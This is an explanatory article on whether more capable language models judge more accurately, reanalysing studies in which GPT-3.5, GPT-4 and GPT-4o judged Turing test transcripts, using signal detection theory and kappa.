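# Do more capable language models judge more accurately? GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their successors as evaluators

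## What a model judge does and how its accuracy is measured

A model judge is a large language model used to evaluate a piece of content. The user gives it a prompt containing the content, a question about it and the form the reply should take. The model returns a label, a score or a choice between two candidates, often with a confidence rating and some reasoning. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Evaluation teams use it mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. They often have people label a small sample and let a model label the rest. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tried to make this arrangement more reliable in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*.

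People might naturally expect a more capable model to give more accurate verdicts, because newer models have become better at mathematics, programming and most other things that people test them on, and judging looks like another such task. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gives a further reason to expect this when the task is detecting AI-written text. Language models produce such text themselves, so the regularities that distinguish it from human writing should in principle be available to them. Before running the experiment in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) registered the question of whether GPT-4 would judge more accurately than GPT-3.5.

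There is also reason to doubt that more capable models judge more accurately. Laubrock borrows a distinction from the psychologist Egon Brunswik between judgments that go wrong because the material offers no valid cues and those that go wrong because the judge uses valid cues badly. A stronger model presumably picks up more cues, but it may not use them properly when asked a direct question. In six openly available models and their assistant versions, Laubrock found that simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states separated human from AI texts well, while the models' own answers did not.

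### Three kinds of judging, three sources of truth

In a Turing test, a person called the interrogator questions a witness by text and decides whether the witness is a human or an AI. In an inverted Turing test, a machine does the judging. A displaced judge is a person who reads the transcript of someone else's conversation. The true labels come from the experimenters' records of which conversations they connected to a person and which to a program.

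A judge may instead read a passage, such as an essay, a news article or a chat message, and decide whether a person or a machine wrote it. The correct label depends on where the text came from, so researchers collect human texts from known writers and generate the AI texts themselves. Laubrock used unpublished chat messages from students in a laboratory course, and every AI message can be traced to the program that generated it. However, Laubrock could not determine whether some students had used AI tools to write their messages.

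The remaining task is to pick the better of two answers, and test sets differ in how they define the correct choice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 model judges on three such sets in *Reliability without Validity*. MT-Bench holds 2,391 comparisons in which human experts said which answer they preferred. JudgeBench holds 350 items, including mathematics and coding problems, with labels for objective correctness. RewardBench holds 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. "Accuracy" on MT-Bench is agreement with expert preferences, so a judge that disagrees with the expert may have a good reason, whereas a judge that disagrees with the correct label on a mathematics problem is wrong.

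### What "more capable" can mean

Much of the early evidence on model judges comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. Newer models replaced both long ago, and how far the early results apply to later models has to be tested for each one.

"More capable" can mean several things. It can mean that a model is larger, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), or that it was released more recently. It can mean that the model uses more reasoning effort, the amount of working-out it does before it answers, which users can often adjust for the same model. It can also mean that the model has a higher general score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model.

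These readings often disagree. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges on MT-Bench by chance-corrected agreement, GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from March 2026, came last, well below GPT-4o from May 2024. On JudgeBench, it ranked above GPT-4o. Norman and colleagues sort their judges into "capability tiers" by how widely people use a model, what it costs and when it came out, and an 8-billion-parameter model sits in the same tier as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A general score like the ECI comes closest to what most people mean by a stronger model, but it doesn't measure how much effort the model put into a particular verdict.

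### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the true label. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy that guessing would reach on the same items. For two classes in equal numbers, the chance level is 50%. When the classes are uneven, it depends on how one guesses. Laubrock's chat corpus contains 61 human and 239 AI messages. Tossing a coin for each message would score 50%, while answering "AI" every time would score 80%.

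Turing test studies usually report the pass rate, the share of verdicts that call a given witness human. This equals the judges' accuracy when the witness is human and their error rate when the witness is an AI. If an AI witness has a pass rate of 70%, the judges identified it correctly 30% of the time.

Where no independent truth exists, researchers report agreement, the share of items on which a judge and a human rater (or two judges) give the same verdict. Raw agreement has the same weakness as raw accuracy, because two raters who both say "good" nine times out of ten will agree most of the time without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

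κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. It can be much lower than the observed agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, cites a case where a model and human raters agreed on 80% of ratings but kappa was only 0.59. One rating category dominated the data, and the formula implies chance agreement of about 51%.

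Norman and colleagues found a gap between raw agreement and kappa for every judge on every benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 21 on MT-Bench by kappa, matched the experts on 84.9% of comparisons but had a kappa of 0.511. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can explain only part of this gap. Chance agreement would have to be about 0.69 to lower 0.849 to 0.511. But they describe MT-Bench's labels as evenly balanced between "A", "B" and "tie", which would make chance agreement only about a third. Ties probably explain the rest, because the raw figure leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. RewardBench has no ties, and kappa there is close to what chance agreement alone predicts. With two evenly balanced labels, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so the same model's 95.6% should give 0.912,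 and Norman and colleagues report 0.898.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Accuracy and kappa each summarise a judge's behaviour in a single number, but a judge can go wrong in two different ways. It may be unable to tell the classes apart, or it may tell them apart reasonably well but favour one answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used in research on perception, measures these two problems separately.

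*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lays out the standard account of such judgments. In AI detection, each item gives the judge some evidence that it is AI-written. AI items give more evidence on average than human items, but the two distributions overlap. The judge answers "AI" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more AI items but also mislabels more human ones. To catch more AI items while mislabeling fewer human ones, a judge needs distributions that overlap less.

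Let H be the share of AI items that the judge calls AI, and F the share of human items that it calls AI, also known as the false-positive rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the judge does not separate the classes. Response bias, c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point. When "AI" is the class to detect, a negative c means the judge leans towards "AI" and a positive c means it leans towards "human".

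Take two invented judges. Judge A is quick to suspect a machine, and judge B is reluctant to.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| AI items called AI (H) | 90% | 50% |
| Human items called AI (F) | 50% | 10% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Response bias c | −0.64 | +0.64 |
| Accuracy when 50% of items are AI | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy when 64% of items are AI | 76% | 64% |
| Kappa when 50% of items are AI | 0.40 | 0.40 |
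| Kappa when 64% of items are AI | 0.43 | 0.34 |

On an even mix, accuracy is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, a formula from the University of Birmingham's teaching notes *Signal Detection Theory*, and both judges score 70%. An unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would score about 74%, so bias lowers each judge's accuracy by about four points. If AI items make up 64% of the set instead, judge A scores 0.64 × 90% + 0.36 × 50%, or about 76%, and judge B scores 0.64 × 50% + 0.36 × 90%, or about 64%. A is no better than B at telling the classes apart, and scores higher only because its bias is towards the more common answer in this set. A reader who saw only the two scores would wrongly conclude that A is a much better judge.

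Kappa does not fix this problem, as the bottom row of the table shows. *Judging the Judges* (2024) partly explains why, on theoretical grounds. Kappa computes chance agreement from each rater's own proportions, so it adjusts away some of the difference between raters that it was meant to measure. Scott's pi, a similar statistic, pools the two raters' proportions instead. On the even mix, it gives both invented judges 0.375, compared with 0.40 under kappa, which lowers their scores slightly for leaning toward one verdict.

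The lean also distorts estimates of how common AI text is. If θ is the true share of AI items, a judge flags a share equal to F + (H − F)θ, a relation that Shen and colleagues use in their correction method. On a set that is half AI, judge A flags 70% of the items and judge B flags 30%.

When the judge sees two items side by side, one from each class, and has to say which is which, the conversion changes. The judge now compares two amounts of evidence. Their difference averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, and so

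d′ = √2 · z(accuracy)

Judges A and B, with a sensitivity of 1.28, are 70% accurate on single items but would be about 82% accurate on pairs. Paired and single-item percentages are therefore not comparable without conversion. The conversion assumes that the judge has no preference for either position in the pair. Position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it is placed, can violate that assumption.

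The formula for d′ assumes that both distributions are normal and equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption for three language models on 168,000 trials of a factual task, and it failed for all three. On a measure that equals 1 when the widths match, the instruction-following models scored between 0.52 and 0.63, compared with roughly 0.80 for human recognition memory. When the widths differ, a change of lean alone can shift d′, so small differences in d′ between two models deserve little weight. The formula also breaks down when a judge labels every item in a class "AI", or none of them, because z is then infinite. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual fix is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items in the class.

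When the judge gives confidence ratings, researchers can avoid part of the problem by using the AUC, the area under the curve that plots H against F for every possible criterion. The AUC equals the probability that a random AI item gets a higher "AI" rating than a random human item, so 0.5 is chance. In pilot work, Laubrock used five different prompts to ask Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 whether German chat messages were written by a human or an AI. The model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI under any prompt, but the AUC of its confidence ratings was between 0.69 and 0.90. The ratings contained a good deal of information about who wrote each message, but the verdicts reflected little of it because the model was extremely biased towards answering "human".

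### Accuracy below chance

A judge that cannot tell the two classes apart has H equal to F, so it scores 50% on an even mix of human and AI items, however strongly it favors one label. A judge's accuracy on such a set falls below 50% only if H is smaller than F, meaning that it labels human items as AI more often than it labels AI items as AI, which makes d′ negative.

A judge that labels 30% of AI items and 60% of human items as AI has an accuracy of 35% and a d′ of −0.78. Reversing every verdict would raise its accuracy to 65% and its d′ to +0.78. This judge is detecting a real difference between the classes but applying the wrong labels, whereas a judge that guessed would gain nothing on average from having its verdicts reversed.

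Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values in human subjects to sampling error or to people pressing the wrong button. Sampling error may explain such values in small studies, since a judge tossing a coin scores 40% or less on 100 items about 3% of the time. For larger and repeated effects, Laubrock draws the stronger conclusion that the evidence behind the verdicts is ordered the wrong way round. The below-chance scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Turing test transcripts in 2024 should be read this way. The inference fails when a set has unequal numbers of human and AI items, because a judge that calls everything human scores 36% when 64% of the items are AI, even though its evidence isn't reversed.

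Reversing the verdicts is not a dependable fix either. Researchers need labelled items to discover that a judge is reversed, and the direction may not hold for other kinds of text. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training data, the model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became reversed on chat messages.

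## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge Turing test transcripts, 2024

The idea of using a machine as the judge in a Turing test predates language models. In *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, Watt (1996) argued that the ordinary test depends heavily on the interrogator. People have a "naive psychology", an evolved faculty for predicting and understanding the behaviour of others, which biases them towards seeing a mind in the system they are testing. Watt's inverted test makes the machine the observer and examines whether it attributes minds to others as a person would.

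Watt's test has an odd pass criterion, which French (2000) quotes in *The Turing Test*, a survey of the Turing test's first fifty years. A machine passes if it cannot tell two humans apart, cannot tell a human from a machine that passes the ordinary Turing test, and can tell a human from a machine that human interrogators would catch. It must match human judges, including their mistakes, so a judge with perfect accuracy would fail because it would catch machines that fool people.

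Watt's later thesis, *Seeing things as people* (1998), took up the objection that the inverted test is unnecessary because an ordinary interrogator could probe a witness for naive psychology. Watt accepted this in principle, but thought that people attribute minds to almost anything, so in practice they are unlikely to question a witness critically enough to do this.

French objects that a mindless program could pass. Suppose researchers ask a large sample of people to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a computer company, and then as the name of air-filled bags worn on the feet to cross swamps. Enough questions like this would give them a profile of typical human answers. A program could then put the same questions to two candidates and call the one closer to the profile human, without understanding minds at all. But the program has to ask its own questions, which a judge that only reads finished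 transcripts cannot do.

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave two language models this same reading task in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*. They kept Watt's reversal of roles but mainly measured accuracy, which compares a judge's verdicts with the truth rather than with what people would have said.

### The transcripts and the judges

The conversations came from a public online Turing test that Jones and Bergen (2023) describe in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* They recruited players through social media. An interrogator exchanged messages with one witness for up to five minutes, then gave a verdict, a confidence rating and an optional reason. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 4,730 games, 793 of them with human witnesses.

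Most of the AI witnesses were GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 with a persona prompt, which is a set of instructions that gives the model a character and a writing style. The most successful prompt, codenamed Dragon, instructed GPT-4 to act young, a little sassy and not very knowledgeable. It also instructed the model to type quickly in lowercase, misspell words, swear now and then and never use a full sentence where a word or two would do. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches patterns in the user's messages and replies from templates.

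Human witnesses passed in 66% of their live games and Dragon in 49.7%. ELIZA passed in 22%, slightly more than the best GPT-3.5 witness at 20%. The website gave more games to witnesses that had already fooled more interrogators, so Dragon played 855 games while the least successful GPT-3.5 witness played 21. Dragon was the most successful of 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings, whereas the human witnesses were whoever was online.

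Rathi and colleagues sampled 500 transcripts from this collection. Half had a human witness, compared with only 17% of the analysed live games, so the chance level for the sample is 50%. The AI witnesses in the other half included ELIZA, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the best-performing GPT-4 witness.

According to the workshop slides of Rathi (2025), also titled *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, the short prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated that the investigator was always human and that the witness was sometimes human and sometimes an AI. The model had to return a verdict, a confidence rating from 0 to 100 and up to 300 characters of reasoning. The prompt contained no example conversations and didn't mention that some AI witnesses had instructions to misspell words and use slang. It also left out the proportion of AI witnesses, so a model could not have exploited the even split.

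Alongside the models, 109 people aged 19 to 31 served as displaced judges. They received nearly the same instructions as the models, then did a practice round. Each person read 50 randomly selected transcripts, and about ten people judged each transcript.

Rathi and colleagues registered five questions before the experiment:

- Is GPT-4 a more accurate judge than GPT-3.5?
- Are displaced human judges more or less accurate than GPT-4?
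- Are displaced judges and GPT-4 more or less accurate than the live interrogators?
- Does the best GPT-4 witness pass as human more or less often than actual humans?
- Can judges identify that witness better than chance?

### What the judges got right and wrong

GPT-3.5 was right on 31.4% of the transcripts and GPT-4 on 36.4%. The live interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time. With 500 transcripts, the sampling error on each model's score is about four points either way, too small to explain results this far below 50%.

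GPT-4 judged human witnesses to be human 34.8% of the time, and the best GPT-4 witness 70.9% of the time. GPT-3.5 and the people who read the transcripts also judged that witness human more often than they did the real humans.

Both models identified ELIZA as an AI every time, which live interrogators had failed to do in 22% of their games with it. This result serves as a check on the experiment, because ELIZA would have come out as human if a model had misunderstood the task or the researchers had accidentally swapped the labels "human" and "AI" in their analysis. It also shows that the models weren't labelling everything that produced sentences as human. The check is an easy one, though, since a judge can recognise a 1960s template program without being able to recognise a modern language model that is trying to pass as human.

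Rathi and colleagues report two different accuracies for the displaced human judges. The 2024 preprint gives 48.6% in one place and 58.2% in another, and Rathi's slides from January 2025 repeat the higher figure. The lower figure is almost certainly correct. The abstract of the published version, by Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2025), describes both AI and displaced human judges as below chance overall, which rules out 58.2%. *Judging the Judges*, a later paper by three of the same four researchers, puts the gap between live and displaced judges at 16.2 percentage points, which is the difference between 64.8% and 48.6%. The preprint also gives 58.2% as the displaced judges' pass rate for human witnesses, so somebody probably copied that pass rate into a sentence about accuracy.

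The error matters for the comparison between people and models because a score of 58.2% would have meant the readers had some ability to tell humans from AI, while 48.6% means they had essentially none.

### Reversed verdicts

The published percentages are enough to calculate GPT-4's sensitivity and response bias. GPT-4 called 34.8% of human witnesses human. Its overall accuracy of 36.4% is the average of its accuracy on the human and AI halves, so it must have been right about 38.0% of the AI witnesses. The same calculation works for the displaced judges if their judgments were split evenly between human and AI witnesses.

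| | GPT-4 | Displaced human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36.4% | 48.6% |
| AI witnesses called AI (H) | 38.0% | 39.0% |
| Human witnesses called AI (F) | 65.2% | 41.8% |
| Sensitivity d′ | −0.70 | −0.07 |
| Response bias c | −0.04 | +0.24 |

Rathi and colleagues do not report d′ or c; the values here are calculated from the percentages. GPT-4 had almost no response bias, since it answered "AI" on about 52% of all transcripts, but its d′ was clearly negative because it gave that answer more often for humans than for AIs. The displaced judges leaned somewhat towards "human" and barely distinguished humans from AIs.

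People and GPT-4 correctly identified AI witnesses at almost the same rate, 39% and 38%. They differed almost entirely on the human witnesses, about two thirds of whom GPT-4 judged to be AI. An explanation of GPT-4's result therefore has to cover why it rejected real people as well as why it accepted the persona.

The reversal also did not apply to every kind of AI witness. GPT-4 never judged ELIZA to be human, and it judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than real people. It would have scored about 67% if the AI half had consisted only of ELIZA, and about 32%, with a d′ of −0.94, if that half had consisted only of the best GPT-4 witness. The overall figure of 36.4% therefore depends on which AI witnesses were in the sample and doesn't measure GPT-4's general accuracy at detecting AI in conversation.

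These numbers make it hard to say whether GPT-4 met Watt's criterion as a judge. It identified the machine that people usually identify. But Watt also required a passing judge to be unable to distinguish humans from a machine that passes the ordinary test, and a judge with a d′ of −0.94 does distinguish them, although it tends to mistake each for the other. It is also unclear whether the best GPT-4 witness passed the ordinary test. Its pass rate in the live games was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, which some would call a pass, but was well below that of human witnesses.

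A looser reading of Watt asks only that the machine reproduce human mistakes. GPT-4 did reproduce one, since both it and the displaced judges rated the best GPT-4 witness as more human than the actual humans. But human verdicts were a poor standard for these transcripts. *Judging the Judges* reports that displaced and live human judges in the 2024 experiment agreed on only 55% of verdicts, not much more than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

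### Why might the verdicts be reversed?

Rathi and colleagues conclude that both people and language models struggle to tell humans from AI when they aren't actively interrogating the witness. This conclusion is reasonable. A live interrogator can follow up on a suspicious answer and ask the questions they find most revealing, while a reader is limited to someone else's questions. The live interrogators also saw how long each reply took, and they did much better than anyone who read the transcripts afterwards.

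The live and displaced judges were different kinds of people, as *Judging the Judges* acknowledges. The live players had come to a Turing test website through social media, and some played many games. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were more accurate when they had played more games or reported knowing more about language models. Some of the 16-point gap could therefore reflect practice or interest. When the same laboratory later drew both groups from one population, the gap shrank to four points and was not statistically significant.

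Being unable to ask questions also doesn't explain GPT-4's accuracy of 36.4%, because a judge with less information should move towards 50%, as the displaced people did at 48.6%. Something in the transcripts must have misled GPT-4. Neither model could question witnesses live in this experiment, so there is no evidence that interaction would have helped them.

Writing style is the most plausible candidate. Rathi and colleagues sorted the judges' reasons into categories, as Jones and Bergen had done for live interrogators. In the live games, 35% of reasons concerned linguistic style and 27% social and emotional traits. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators often cited an informal tone, such as slang or abbreviations, when they judged an AI witness to be human. When they correctly identified a real human, they rarely cited informal tone and more often cited a believable backstory.

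Informality was thus a cue that the AI witnesses were prompted to give and that real people gave less reliably. Jones and Bergen tested part of this directly by varying how many mistakes a prompt asked for. A version of the Dragon prompt that asked for fewer mistakes had a pass rate of 35%, against 50% for Dragon itself. The version with more mistakes also did better in two other comparisons, though one of them included a witness with only 16 games.

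GPT-4 ranked the persona highest, ordinary people next and ELIZA lowest. A judge that treated sloppy, casual writing as a sign of a person would produce the same order, and would also reject many real people for writing too plainly or too correctly. This explanation is consistent with the results, but testing it properly would require editing the style of the transcripts and showing them to the models again, which Rathi and colleagues did not do.

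GPT-4 may also have preferred the best GPT-4 witness because the text came from the same model. That can't fully explain the preference, because GPT-3.5 and the human readers also judged that witness to be human more often than they did real people.

Whatever the cause, the live interrogators' verdicts show that the transcripts contained usable evidence. So does a statistical analysis of the witnesses' wording, which separated humans from AI better than GPT-4's verdicts did. A year later, GPT-4o's verdicts were no longer reversed overall, but they leaned strongly towards "human".

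### Was GPT-4 a better judge than GPT-3.5?

GPT-4 scored five percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. Rathi and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant (z = 1.17, p = 0.24), so they concluded, on their first registered question, that GPT-4 was no more accurate. However, a high p-value is weak evidence of no difference, and a little more can be learned from the data in this case.

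GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the same 500 transcripts and gave the same verdict on 69% of them. They disagreed on the other 155 or so, and since there were only two possible verdicts, exactly one model was right each time. Overall, GPT-4 was right on 182 transcripts, 25 more than GPT-3.5's 157, so it must have been right on about 90 of the 155 and GPT-3.5 on about 65.

| | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong | Total |
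|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 right | 92 | 90 | 182 |
| GPT-4 wrong | 65 | 253 | 318 |
| Total | 157 | 343 | 500 |

This table is again reconstructed from rounded percentages, so the real counts may differ by one or two. A paired comparison such as McNemar's test uses only the 155 transcripts on which the judges disagree. If the two models were equally accurate, each should be right on about half of these. GPT-4 was right on 90 and GPT-3.5 on 65, which gives p = 0.045 without the usual correction for small counts and p = 0.054 with it. The 95% interval for GPT-4's advantage runs from almost zero to about ten percentage points.

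The simple paired test probably overstates the precision of the comparison, because it treats every transcript as independent evidence when many share a witness. If GPT-4 happened to be better at spotting one particular persona, dozens of verdicts would change at once, and another set of personas might favour GPT-3.5. The analysis behind the published z-value may have allowed for this variation. Even an ordinary test that ignores the pairing gives z = 1.67 from the same percentages, so the published figure of 1.17 must come from a more conservative model. The evidence is better described as borderline than as showing no difference.

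Even if GPT-4's five-point advantage were real, it would mean only that GPT-4 was less far below chance. Both models scored under 50%, so neither was useful to someone who took its verdicts at face value. GPT-3.5's d′ must have been −0.97 or lower, because an accuracy of 31.4% on an even mix allows no value closer to zero. Someone who knew in advance to flip every verdict would have been right 68.6% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 63.6% with GPT-4, so the older model would have been more useful to them.

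The two models also made many of the same mistakes. By the reconstructed counts, both were wrong on about 253 transcripts, just over half the set, compared with about 218 expected if their errors were unrelated. Kappa between the two models is about 0.38, which researchers usually call fair agreement. Whatever misled GPT-3.5 seems to have misled GPT-4 as well, and GPT-4's general improvement removed at most a small part of the problem.

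### Fifty transcripts in a row

The human readers had an advantage over the models in the main experiment because each person read 50 transcripts and could compare witnesses, while the models judged each transcript on its own. Rathi and colleagues therefore also presented 50 randomly chosen transcripts to GPT-4 one after another. Rathi's slides label this a test of in-context learning, which means learning from the text a model is given, without any change to its parameters.

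GPT-4 judged 29 of 50 transcripts correctly, an accuracy of 58%. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 71%, which includes the accuracy expected from pure guessing. This sample is too small to show whether GPT-4 matched or beat displaced humans. Their accuracy is given as 58.2% in the slides, about the same as GPT-4's, but the corrected figure is 48.6%, which is lower.

The interval excludes 36.4%, which suggests that serial presentation had an effect. It may have helped GPT-4 detect that the same persona kept returning with the same slang and deliberate typos, a pattern that no single transcript could reveal. But the interval assumes 50 independent verdicts, and GPT-4 had the earlier transcripts and its own answers in its context, so an early decision about what an AI sounds like could affect every later verdict. One sequence of 50 is therefore closer to a single trial than to 50, and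 a different order might have produced a quite different score. Repeating the run with many random orders, and scoring the same 50 transcripts one at a time for comparison, would show whether the improvement was real.

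## GPT-4o repeats the test, 2025: a lean towards "human"

In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, as the machine judge. GPT-4o was right on 49% of the transcripts. It judged almost every witness to be human, including most of the AIs, whereas GPT-4 in 2024 had mistaken about two thirds of the real people for AIs.

### The new games

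The conversations came from 111 undergraduates who took part for course credit. In each round, they were randomly assigned to be interrogators or human witnesses. A game lasted up to five minutes, and the interrogator could end it early. The students completed 616 games, 395 with an AI witness and 221 with a human one.

Another 50 participants from the same population served as displaced judges. Each read 50 randomly chosen transcripts, for a total of 2,500 verdicts, about four per transcript. The researchers ran half of the live games, then half of the reading sessions, then the rest of each, so timing is unlikely to explain a difference between the two studies. GPT-4o read each transcript separately, with the same instructions as the displaced judges.

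ELIZA was again one of the AI witnesses. The others were GPT-4o itself under nine prompts, three of which the researchers used far more often than the rest. TIKTOK instructed the model to write informally and make spelling and grammar errors, SARDONIC to play a sarcastic, moody character, and MINIMAL only to persuade the interrogator that it was human. All the prompts also included the current time, a name, a location and some recent news, so that questions about the date or the headlines would not expose the witness.

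Unlike the 2024 experiment, this design allows a fair comparison between live and displaced people. But it can't fairly compare GPT-4 with GPT-4o, because the transcripts, the witnesses and the share of AI witnesses all changed along with the judge. Rathi, Bergen and Jones did not run GPT-4 on the new transcripts or GPT-4o on the old ones. The change in human witnesses, from visitors to a public website to students, may matter most. If the students wrote more casually, a judge that treats casual writing as a sign of a person would label more of them human without being any better at the task.

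### Sensitivity and lean

GPT-4o identified 92% of the human witnesses correctly but only 25% of the AI witnesses, and it answered "human" on 81% of all transcripts. *Judging the Judges* gives the same breakdown for the two groups of people, so d′ and c can be worked out for all three. The last three rows of this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | GPT-4o | Displaced judges | Live interrogators |
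|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 60% | 64% |
| AI witnesses called AI (H) | 25% | 53% | 60% |
| Human witnesses called AI (F) | 8% | 27% | 29% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Response bias c | +1.04 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Accuracy with the same d′ and no lean | 64% | 63% | 66% |

GPT-4o was significantly less accurate than either group of people. Its sensitivity to the difference between humans and machines, measured by d′, was about the same as the displaced judges', but its response bias was almost four times as large. The d′ values therefore don't support Rathi, Bergen and Jones's suggestion that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people. A judge with GPT-4o's sensitivity and no lean would have scored about 64% on these transcripts, about 15 points more than GPT-4o did. Response bias lowered the displaced judges' accuracy by only about three points.

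Because GPT-4o rarely answered "AI", that answer was fairly reliable. Based on the published rates, it labelled about 99 AI witnesses and 18 human witnesses as AI, so about 85% of its "AI" verdicts were correct, compared with about 78% for the displaced human judges. Someone who wanted to avoid mistaking people for AI would have preferred GPT-4o to those judges, if they could accept missing three quarters of the AI witnesses.

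None of these judges beat the rule of always answering "AI", which would have scored 64% because AI witnesses made up 64% of the games. The live interrogators only matched it. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for a known mix of witnesses as c = ln(human share / AI share) / d′. For GPT-4o this is about −0.79, a strong lean towards "AI", which would have raised its accuracy to about 68%. That is only four points better than always answering "AI", and a judge would have to know the mix to choose that criterion.

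### How much of the sensitivity comes from ELIZA?

The 25% figure pools all the AI witnesses, some of which were easier to identify than others. GPT-4o recognised ELIZA as an AI 84% of the time, and the displaced judges 88% of the time. GPT-4o judged the TIKTOK witness to be human 95% of the time, three percentage points more often than it did real people. That difference would be within sampling error even if TIKTOK played a quarter of the AI games. The displaced judges called TIKTOK human 84% of the time and real people 73% of the time, a statistically significant gap. So this persona misled the human readers more than it misled GPT-4o, after adjusting for how readily each judge answered "human" in general.

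If ELIZA supplied most of GPT-4o's correct "AI" verdicts, the pooled d′ says little about how well it detects language models. The number of ELIZA games isn't in the text of *Judging the Judges*, but the design limits it. There were ten AI witnesses, ELIZA was one of four that the researchers favoured, and students met about four AI witnesses each without repeats. Its share of the AI games was therefore probably between a tenth and a quarter. Removing ELIZA at different assumed shares gives these approximate sensitivities:

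| Assumed ELIZA share of AI games | GPT-4o d′ without ELIZA | Displaced judges d′ without ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 25% | −0.21 | 0.39 |

At the low end, GPT-4o remains close to the human readers. At the high end, it could not tell GPT-4o witnesses from people at all, while the readers still could to some extent. GPT-4o therefore separated the classes as well as people did in the pooled set, but perhaps not for modern AI witnesses. Rathi, Bergen and Jones may well be right that it was less sensitive, but the gap in overall accuracy is poor evidence for that. They released the transcripts and data, so anyone could settle this by counting the ELIZA games.

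d′ also assumes that the evidence is equally spread for human and AI witnesses, but a group of AI witnesses that ranges from ELIZA to TIKTOK probably varies more than the humans do. This matters when two judges have very different criteria, because comparing them then requires predicting how one would behave at the other's criterion. If GPT-4o had called 27% of humans AI, as the displaced judges did, then under the equal-spread formula it would have correctly identified about 55% of AI witnesses, compared with their 53%. If the spread of the human evidence is only 0.6 times that of the AI evidence, a ratio like those Cacioli measured for instruction-following models on a factual task, the prediction falls to about 42%.

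GPT-4o correctly identified 92% of human witnesses but 25% of AI witnesses. No plausible adjustment for ELIZA or unequal spread would remove this lean towards "human".

### Agreement with people

Watt's inverted test measures whether a machine attributes minds as people do, so *Judging the Judges* also reports how closely the judges agreed. Kappa was 0.20 between GPT-4o and the live interrogators, and 0.27 between GPT-4o and the consensus of the displaced judges. It was 0.429 between displaced and live people, and 0.544 among the displaced judges. Rathi, Bergen and Jones conclude that GPT-4o is much worse than people are at matching human judgments.

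GPT-4o's lean towards "human" again explains some of this gap. It answered "human" on 81% of transcripts and the live interrogators on about 51%, so they had to disagree on at least 30% of games. That limits kappa to about 0.39, which is lower than the value displaced and live people reached. GPT-4o got about half of that maximum. The displaced judges answered "human" at nearly the same rate as the live interrogators, so their maximum was about 0.90, and they also got about half. (Their raw agreement of 68% would imply a kappa nearer 0.36 than 0.429, so the two published figures may come from slightly different comparisons.) GPT-4o fails Watt's test in practice, because its verdicts often differ from people's. But most of the failure could come from how readily it answers "human", and its ranking of the witnesses could be almost as close to people's as another human reader's would be.

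The displaced judges did not become more accurate over their 50 transcripts. They received no feedback until the end, and being able to compare witnesses was apparently not enough for them to learn. GPT-4 had scored 58% in a single run of 50 transcripts in a row, which suggested that such comparison might help. The result for people is a further reason to doubt that another run would produce the same score. The judges' knowledge of language models and experience with them did not predict accuracy either.

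### What GPT-4o looked for

GPT-4o's stated reasons resembled the displaced judges' and mostly concerned style and social or emotional traits. But it was much more likely than people to cite politeness and perfect grammar as reasons for answering "AI", and an informal tone or humour as reasons for answering "human". GPT-4o also sorted both its own and the people's reasons into categories, so any quirk in how it reads them affects the comparison.

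These reasons would explain both the lean and the success of TIKTOK. A judge that answers "AI" only when it sees politeness or flawless grammar will answer "human" whenever both are missing. The TIKTOK witness was designed to lack both, and most students' chat messages probably lacked them too. Human judges sometimes relied on the same cue. In one published example game, a judge was completely certain that the TIKTOK witness was human because it used abbreviations such as "hbu" and "prob".

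However, the reasons a model gives are weak evidence of what produced its verdict, because it can write a plausible explanation for an answer it reached in some other way.

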